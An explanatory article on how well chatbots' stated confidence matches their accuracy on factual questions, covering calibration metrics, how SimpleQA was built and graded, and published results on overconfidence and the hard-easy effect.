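# How well chatbots' stated confidence matches their accuracy on factual questions

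## What does it mean for a chatbot's confidence to be calibrated?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A user can ask a chatbot a factual question and also ask how likely the answer is to be right. The chatbot will reply with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Researchers call these reports calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. The idea and most ways of measuring it predate chatbots and come largely from weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment.

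Checking whether a chatbot's 95% confidence is calibrated requires all the answers it gave at 95%, both right and wrong. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the correct answer is Michio Sugeno. If a chatbot names someone else and says it is 95% sure, that error alone is no evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 95% is still wrong one time in twenty. Collecting many such errors doesn't help, because selecting only wrong answers sets the accuracy to zero and makes any confidence above zero look excessive, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove formally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

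Stated confidence is the probability, given in a model's own words or numbers, that its answer is right. Many papers call this verbalised confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. Wei and colleagues obtained stated confidence by asking for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100% in the same reply.

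How a chatbot is asked for its confidence matters a good deal, at least for small models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models to state their confidence both as a whole number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". Across questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 would mean that both formats ranked the answers in the same order. But the numbers varied little, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher.

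### Other ways to read confidence from a model

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the option the model picks can serve as a measure of confidence. For an open question, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Token probabilities become hard to interpret once a model writes out its working. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. If the working already names option C as the answer, that statement biases the probability of C on the final line, so the probability is no longer a clean measure of doubt about the question.

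Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and measure answer frequency, the share of attempts on which it gives the same answer. Wei and colleagues used 100 attempts per question. The advantage of this method is that the model doesn't need to be able to describe its own confidence. But the answers vary because the program generates text partly by random draw, and Matta and colleagues point out that treating answer frequency as a degree of belief requires assuming that the model produces each answer in proportion to how strongly it "believes" it. Most work that relies on answer frequency makes this assumption without stating it.

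A chatbot can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which SimpleQA grades as "not attempted". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones with four options and put 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right. When a fifth option let it decline, under a prompt that urged caution, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined the remaining 56.6%. Its score for "correct given attempted", the share of attempted questions it got right, was therefore 69.1% (30.0 out of 43.4).

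Abstention gives only a yes or no for each question, and it depends on both a model's confidence and how much confidence the model requires before answering. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was about 77%. Another model with the same confidence but a lower threshold would answer more often. The four models in the study declined between 27% and 82% of questions.

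These measures are not interchangeable. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence in its answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and the measure built from token probabilities. Evidence that a model's token probabilities are well calibrated therefore does not establish that the percentage the user sees is well calibrated too.

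### One hundred answers, scored

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 42 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 20 of those are right.

A calibration plot shows confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. This model is 70% accurate at 90% confidence and 50% accurate at 60% confidence. Both points lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, whereas points above it would indicate underconfidence.

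Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. Mean confidence here is 78% and accuracy is 62%, so the model is overconfident by 16 points. Because this figure is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model's stated confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half, the difference is zero.

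Expected calibration error, or ECE, does not let them cancel so easily. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin regardless of direction, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16

ECE equals the overconfidence in this example only because confidence exceeds accuracy at both levels. Real models use more than two levels, so researchers have to choose where each bin begins and ends, and that choice can change the result. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 bins to 10, the ECE of one of their measures fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data. ECE is still widely used, and Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, wonders whether it is simply easy and good enough for most purposes.

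The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81, while at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36:

Brier score = (42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.254

The 18 wrong answers at 90% account for more than half of the total. A program that gave 50% confidence for every answer would score 0.25 however many were right, so by this measure, this model's confidence is slightly worse than no information. The score also rewards truthful probabilities, which is why ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) built *ConfidenceBench*, a calibration test for chatbots, around it.

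Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. With 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, there are 2,356 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 840 of them, the two tie in 1,156, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 360. AUROC is therefore (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results and finds that most values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, across various ways of measuring confidence.

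If the model gave the same 100 answers but reported 62% confidence in each, its confidence would match its accuracy exactly. ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score would improve to 0.236, but the reported confidence would no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. If the model instead reported 70% where it used to report 90%, and 50% where it used to report 60%, ECE would again be zero, and readers could still tell the more accurate group of answers from the less accurate one.

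| Stated confidence | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 78% | 16 points | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| 62% every time | 62% | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 50% | 62% | 0 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |

Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts, which account for the scores in all three rows. The first part, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right, and here it is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The formula then adds a penalty for miscalibration (reliability) and subtracts a credit for sorting (resolution). The original reports have a penalty of 0.028 and a credit of 0.010, which gives a score of 0.254. Stating 62% every time removes both the penalty and the credit, while stating 70% or 50% removes only the penalty.

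Stated confidence can be nearly constant in practice, as in the 62% example. Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence measures on 842 factual and mathematical questions, of which the models got about 28% right. They measured stated confidence by converting the five verbal labels into probabilities and calibrating them. This gave a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed near the average, never rising above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

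A larger model can show the opposite fault. Matta and colleagues gave 1,500 SimpleQA questions to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Its stated confidence was close to certainty on almost every question and had an AUROC of 0.56, while answer frequency, measured over 16 attempts per question, had an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration error also differed widely. On a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root, stated confidence scored 0.778 and answer frequency 0.251.

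Comparisons between models or tests need care because calibration depends on both the model and the questions, and the score changes with accuracy even if nothing else does. Suppose a second model gives 90% confidence to the same fraction of its right answers as the first, and to the same fraction of its wrong ones, but gets 80 questions right instead of 62. Its mean confidence is 79%, so it is not overconfident on average, and its ECE is about 0.07. Its AUROC is still 0.60, so it is no better than the first model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) works out the general case.

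### Fact, signal and report

Three things lie behind any percentage a model states, and the model can have or lack each of them. The first is the fact itself, which lets it answer "Sugeno" when asked about the 2010 award. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can recall from training, without search or other tools. The second is a usable signal of whether it has the fact, meaning something in its workings that tends to differ between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. The third is an accurate report of that signal, with a high number when the signal is strong and a low one when it is weak.

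A model's stated confidence can match its internal state without matching its accuracy. Suppose a model is asked the same question about an award 100 times and gives thirty different names, each with "95%" attached. The variation suggests that it doesn't know the answer, but the stated confidence doesn't reflect this. If it instead gives the same wrong name all 100 times, the consistency of its answers gives no sign of a problem, and the 95% may accurately reflect its internal state. Yona and colleagues call errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They use the term "faithful uncertainty" for a match between a model's wording and its internal state. Calibration instead compares the model's wording with how often its answers are correct, so a model could meet the standard of faithful uncertainty and still be badly calibrated if its internal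 state were a poor guide to the truth.

A test of stated confidence therefore measures the signal and the report together, so a bad score does not by itself show where the fault lies. In the example of the 100 answers, changing 90% to 70% and 60% to 50% fully corrected the report. But no relabelling of the two groups could raise the AUROC above 0.60, because the 18 wrong answers in the upper group have the same stated confidence as the 42 right ones. Telling them apart would take a finer signal. Stated confidence alone cannot show whether the model already has such a signal internally and fails to report it.

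Training can alter the fact, the signal and the report separately, so it matters which stage a model has reached. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward), then turns it into an assistant. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. When it gives its confidence last, the number depends on the working and the answer as well as on the question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this set-up.

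## What did SimpleQA find about stated confidence?

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024, mainly to measure how often language models answer short factual questions correctly. Wei and colleagues also used it for two brief experiments on calibration. When they asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence, all four gave percentages well above their accuracy. The interpretation of that gap depends partly on how OpenAI chose the questions and which answers it counted as correct.

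### Writing and checking the questions

OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write the questions. Each question had to have one indisputable answer. For example, a trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The question had to ask for a city or a company. For the same reason, trainers had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about the partner of Meredith, a character in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy*, had to name a season, since new episodes could change the answer. Trainers could not fix this problem by adding "as of 2023".

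One SimpleQA question is which American TV station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). Another is the exact date the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold (October 23, 2018). About a third of the answers are dates, and about a quarter are people. Few readers would know such facts offhand, but most are easy to look up. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

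The questions also had to be hard. Trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it incorrectly. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the older GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier and the set more useful for comparing small models. This filter lowers accuracy on SimpleQA, so it may explain some of the overconfidence.

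A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI discarded the question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer thought more than one answer could be right, or if the answer might change over time. It also required the trainers' sources to include at least two websites.

To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read these and found that the grader had misjudged 15 and the trainer had made mistakes on 13, such as giving only a year when the question required a full date. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions or their reference answers. For example, a question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition has two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

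Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, and a later revision, SimpleQA Verified, corrects some of the faults. Errors on this scale can't explain much of the overconfidence. Even if every faulty question caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model's measured accuracy would fall by only about three percentage points.

### How a reply gets its grade

ChatGPT compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades by asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst, adds that van Dijk may have scored too, and includes a statement of uncertainty counts as incorrect, because it contradicts the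 reference answer despite the hedging.

SimpleQA grades a right answer as correct even if the model hedges. For example, when asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that answers Malia and Sasha but adds "I'm not sure" is still correct. Doubt affects the grade only when it stops the model from completing an answer. A reply of just "Malia" is graded incorrect, but if the model names Malia and says it is unsure about the other child, the reply is graded "not attempted". Likewise, if the reference answer is 120,000, a reply of 100,000 is incorrect, but "around 100,000" is graded "not attempted" because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

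The researchers read 300 replies graded by this automatic method, 100 with each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. They did not formally study how well the grading works.

SimpleQA's grades measure how often a model is right and how often it declines to answer, but not whether it expressed doubt about its wrong answers. A model that expresses doubt about every wrong answer can therefore receive the same grades as one that never does.

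### Scores for eight models

Wei and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The results below are from 2024, and both companies have since released much stronger models. All figures are percentages except the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of "correct" and "correct given attempted".

| Model, 2024 | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
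|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 22.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 |

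The published table has 38.0 for GPT-4o's "correct given attempted", but 38.2 out of 99.0 is 38.6.

No model answered even half of the questions correctly. According to *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, the company's models answered without browsing the web, so their scores reflect what they learned in training. The trainers had chosen questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which could have made the set unfairly hard for those models alone. But Claude's scores were also low, so Wei and colleagues think the set is probably hard for leading models in general.

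The models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got most of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly but declined about a third of the questions, so a larger share of its attempts were right. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini answered almost the same number correctly, but o1-mini, a reasoning model, declined 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini less than 1%. OpenAI suggests that o1-mini and o1-preview may be able to use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. If so, o1-mini often failed to do this, since nearly nine in ten of its attempts were wrong.

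These scores also show roughly what calibrated confidence would look like on SimpleQA. If GPT-4o attempted every question and got 38% right, its stated confidence would have to average about 38%. GPT-4o-mini's would have to average about 9%, so it would have to rate nearly all of its answers as probably wrong.

### What happened when models gave a percentage

In the first calibration experiment, the researchers asked chatbots for a best guess followed by their confidence as a percentage, in a fixed format. They graded the answers, sorted them by stated confidence into 15 bins of equal width, and plotted the accuracy in each bin against the average stated confidence.

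Asking for a best guess encourages a model to answer even when it would normally decline. The model can give such a guess a low confidence percentage, as a calibrated model would, so the request need not make it look overconfident.

The plot covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. For all four, accuracy rose with stated confidence, which Wei and colleagues call a "reassuring sign" that the models have some notion of confidence. But accuracy was well below stated confidence, so they concluded that models "consistently overstate their confidence". GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller counterparts, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini.

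The upward slope is limited evidence that stated confidence is useful, because the curve treats a bin of ten answers the same as a bin of several thousand. If a model states 95% for nearly everything, its few low-confidence answers may well be less accurate, which makes the curve rise, but the percentage won't help users judge most of its answers. The Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested on SimpleQA had almost this problem. Wei and colleagues do not report AUROC, so we don't know how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in their experiment.

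The larger models may have been better calibrated because they were better at judging which of their answers were right, or only because they knew more. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had both stated 80% confidence on every question, then with the accuracy in the table above, GPT-4o would have been overconfident by about 42 points and GPT-4o-mini by about 71. GPT-4o would have looked much better calibrated, even though neither model's percentages would have helped a reader decide which answers to trust.

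Wei and colleagues plot these results but give no ECE or other measure of calibration error, so the plots show that the models were overconfident but not exactly by how much. They also did not test the calibration of the Claude models, so the finding that every model overstated its confidence covers only four models from one company. It also covers only short answers, and the researchers say it is an open question whether accuracy on short-answer questions carries over to long replies with many facts.

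### What happened when models answered 100 times

The second experiment used the same prompt but measured confidence by how often a model gave the same answer, instead of by the percentage it stated. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the program draws each token according to the model's unadjusted probabilities. They grouped identical answers and kept only the most frequent one for each question. If a model named Michio Sugeno in 40 of its 100 attempts, and every other name less often, they would grade Sugeno as its answer, with a frequency of 40%.

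The researchers then sorted the questions by this frequency into 30 bins, with about the same number of questions in each, and compared frequency with accuracy. For a calibrated model, the two would match.

Accuracy again rose with confidence for all four models, and the larger model in each pair was again better calibrated. The best calibrated was o1-preview, whose answer frequency was roughly equal to its accuracy. In the first experiment, the same model, given the same prompt, stated percentages that were too high. Its answer frequency was therefore a fairly accurate guide to how likely it was to be right, and a better one than its stated confidence, but a user who asks a question only once sees just the stated percentage.

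Some of the agreement between frequency and accuracy could come from how the researchers matched answers. They compared strings of text, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" would count as different answers, as would "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018". A model that always gave the same answer in different forms would appear less consistent than it was, which would lower its measured confidence and make it look less overconfident. Wei and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, which is probably small for one-word answers and larger for names and dates.

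### How large was the gap?

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured the calibration error that the OpenAI plots leave out. Chhikara asked nine models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, requesting an answer and a confidence score for each. Three of the models were from OpenAI, four were from Meta's Llama series, and the other two were Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's QwQ. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers using the same three grades, and Chhikara calculated ECE with bins ten percentage points wide.

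Chhikara then gave the models the same questions with four possible answers to choose from. The table shows both sets of results, with the models in order of accuracy on the open questions.

| Model | Correct, open | Not attempted, open | ECE, open | Correct, with options | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 7.9% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 6.2% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
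| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 16.5% | 0.760 | 55.8% | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 6.8% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| QwQ 32B | 7.6% | 4.0% | 0.680 | 51.7% | 0.253 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 8.8% | 0.631 | 50.3% | 0.285 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 18.8% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 33.3% | 0.799 | 45.6% | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

On the open questions, even GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.450, meaning its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average. For the smallest models, the difference was about 80 points. Chhikara gives the example of a leading model that was asked who received the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award and wrongly answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence.

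Two of these models also appear in OpenAI's results, with similar accuracy. GPT-4o got 38.2% right in OpenAI's test and 35.1% in Chhikara's, while GPT-4o-mini got about 8.5% in both. Both models declined to answer more often in Chhikara's test, which used a different prompt and grader. Chhikara used GPT-4o-mini to grade every model after finding that small models often misgraded their own answers, particularly by failing to recognise replies that did not attempt the question.

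Adding a model's ECE to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. This assumes that the model is overconfident in every bin, which is reasonable for models that get so few answers right. The estimate is about 80% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-4 Turbo and 83% for GPT-4o-mini, although their accuracy ranged from 35% down to 8%. For all nine models, the estimate falls between 70% and 89%. Excluding questions a model declined would raise these figures by at most about three points.

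So the OpenAI models seem to have stated about the same confidence on average, regardless of their accuracy. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.30 lower than GPT-4o-mini's, and its 27-point advantage in accuracy matches about nine-tenths of that difference. This supports the view that larger models look better calibrated on SimpleQA mainly because they got more answers right, while stating only slightly lower confidence. The two Llama 3 models differ in the same way, except that the larger one appears to have been slightly more confident, since its accuracy was eight points higher but its ECE was only 0.05 lower.

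ECE also depends on how much confidence a model states. Llama 4 Scout got about half as many questions right as Llama 3 70B but had a lower ECE, because its average stated confidence was around 70%, compared with about 89% for Llama 3 70B. Scout was still very overconfident, since it got only 7% of questions right.

The size of the gap also depended on the questions. Chhikara repeated the test on 2,922 items from FaVIQ, a dataset built from questions people had asked when looking for information, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, an older and easier collection. All nine models had a lower ECE on FaVIQ than on SimpleQA, and lower still on TriviaQA. GPT-4o got 56% of the FaVIQ items right with an ECE of 0.315, and 90% of the TriviaQA questions right with an ECE of 0.071. Chhikara also compared types of question and found particularly poor calibration on those about people.

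### Why answer options reduced the error

Psychologists have found that people are less overconfident when they consider other possible answers before deciding. Chhikara tested whether something similar would help language models. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote three wrong but plausible answers of the same type as the right one, such as three other dates if the answer was a date. The model being tested then saw all four answers in random order, chose one and stated its confidence.

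When SimpleQA questions came with answer options, every model was more accurate and had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-4o's calibration showed the biggest relative improvement, with its ECE falling from 0.450 to 0.037 as its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. The models also almost stopped declining to answer. Gemma 2 declined a third of the open questions but fewer than 2% of those with options. Chhikara concludes that explicit options help models recalibrate their confidence when they cannot reliably produce an answer on their own.

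A simpler explanation, supported by the figures, is that accuracy rose because the questions were easier, while most models' stated confidence stayed roughly the same. Choosing from four answers is much easier than recalling one, and a blind guess will be right a quarter of the time. Accuracy rose by between 38 and 45 points across the nine models. Mean stated confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most about 77% for GPT-4o and 82% for any of the others. For most of the models, this upper limit is within a few points of the estimated confidence on the open questions. Most models' accuracy therefore moved much closer to their confidence, and GPT-4o's happened to rise far enough to match it.

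Llama 3 70B is a partial exception. Its estimated confidence fell from about 89% to at most 80%, so seeing the alternatives may have made it somewhat more cautious. But that drop accounts for only about nine points of the 52-point fall in its ECE. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, may have become more confident. To test whether considering alternatives makes models more cautious, researchers would need to show them other possible answers without making the right one easier to find.

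Adding answer options sometimes led a model to choose a wrong answer to a question it had already answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini got about 366 questions right without options, but chose a wrong option on 109 of them (30%). GPT-4o did so on 137 of about 1,520 (9%). One correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model can reliably answer the question, especially if the model is small. GPT-4o-mini's result may also be worse because it wrote the wrong options itself, and some could be answers it is especially likely to choose.

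On TriviaQA, where the models already did well, the options slightly worsened the calibration of the two strongest models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its ECE increased from 0.071 to 0.083. GPT-4 Turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara thinks the options probably inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. That cannot fully explain GPT-4o's result. It got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, so even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been about 0.045. Nearly half of its calibration error, at least, must have come from stating too little confidence in answers that were usually right.

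## Is the overconfidence produced by choosing hard questions?

SimpleQA kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong, which could make even a calibrated model look overconfident. The size of the distortion depends on how consistently a model repeats its mistakes and how often other models make the same ones.

Suppose a model states 60% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It always gets the same 600 right and the other 400 wrong, so it is calibrated overall. Trainers then ask it each question four times and keep only the questions it gets wrong at least once, which leaves the 400. On these, its accuracy is zero but its stated confidence is still 60%, so it looks overconfident by 60 percentage points.

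Now suppose the model has an independent 60% chance of being right each time it answers any of the questions. The chance of four right answers in a row is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the trainers discard about 130 questions and keep about 870. The model still has a 60% chance of being right on each of those, so the filter doesn't lower its accuracy.

Real models probably fall in between. If a model is always right on 300 questions, always wrong on 200, and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 500, the filter keeps about 635 questions. The model's accuracy on these is 41%, and it looks overconfident by 19 points.

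The filter can also distort results for models that weren't used in the filtering, if they get the same questions wrong. Claude's low scores on SimpleQA may partly reflect mistakes it shares with GPT-4, in which case the filter would exaggerate Claude's overconfidence too.

The objection applies only to questions chosen because models got them wrong. If trainers had chosen obscure questions without looking at any model's answers, low accuracy would not excuse high confidence. A model can detect obscurity from the question itself and state a low confidence, such as 20%.

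Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. Some claimed that overconfidence arises because experimenters use unrepresentative questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) offered a theory of when overconfidence should appear, disappear or reverse. But according to Harvey (1997), some overconfidence seems to remain even when the questions are representative.

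### Tests that nobody filtered against the models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions that nobody had filtered against those models. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap.

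The table averages the results for each set across the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
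| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |

So models can be overconfident without a filter, but the average gap here is much smaller than on SimpleQA, and on the two easiest sets it reverses into underconfidence. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones.

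How well GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions. It got 97% of the SciQ questions right with 92% confidence, and 85% of the BoolQ questions right with 93% confidence. On the logic puzzles it got only 36% right, about the same as on SimpleQA, but stated 86% confidence. This 50-point gap is at least as large as the one Chhikara's results suggest for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and it can't come from a filter based on OpenAI models' errors. However, logic puzzles don't test recall of facts, and this result rests on only 86 questions. The researchers dropped the other 144 because at least one model didn't give a usable reply.

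The same puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four of the 11 models got about 96% right, and their stated confidence averaged 94%. The other seven got about 37% right, but their stated confidence still averaged 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, while confidence differed by only 16.

Results were similar on a Chinese licensing exam for nurses, which was also written for people. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, researchers asked four chatbots 237 questions from the exam and had them rate their confidence out of 10. GPT-4o rated its confidence at least 8 on 98% of its answers and got 70% right. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so on 99% and got 86% right. A rating of 8 is not a probability of 80%, so these figures don't measure calibration exactly, but they do show that confidence barely differed between the weaker model and the stronger one.

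### Varying difficulty with life tables

Comparing logic puzzles with trivia changes the type of question as well as its difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to change only the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might guess that a 25-year-old American man will die at 78, and state 35% confidence that this is within five years.

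The researchers did not need real people to grade the answers. They took death rates from the US Social Security Administration's life tables and calculated the chance that each guess would fall within the margin. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, this is

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*

where Sᵢ is the chance that a person of that sex and current age survives to age *i*, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. A narrow margin makes the question harder. Even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8% across the test.

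On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the true probability rose by 82.

The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Both groups were about equally accurate (54.2% and 52.8%), so the gap came from their stated confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also tracked difficulty more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the most extreme of the chat models, averaged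 about 80% confidence and hardly adjusted it for difficulty.

Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' working, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. Excluding every answer with any evidence of table values narrowed the difference in ECE only slightly, to 0.044 for reasoning models against 0.133 for chat models. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 answers left, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 692 and 483 left, provide better evidence. Their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.071, both below the best chat model's 0.084.

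### Why confidence changes less than accuracy

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect as regression to the mean. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but affects confidence only through an imperfect signal of how hard the question is. A model with no such signal could do no better than state its average accuracy on every question. It would be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones, even though its average confidence matched its average accuracy.

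A model whose confidence only partly tracks difficulty can still be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, though by less than if its confidence never changed. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 70%, and its confidence moves half as far from 70% as its accuracy does. On a set of questions where it gets 30% right, its average confidence is 50%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. On a set where it gets 90% right, its average confidence is 80%, so it is underconfident by 10 points.

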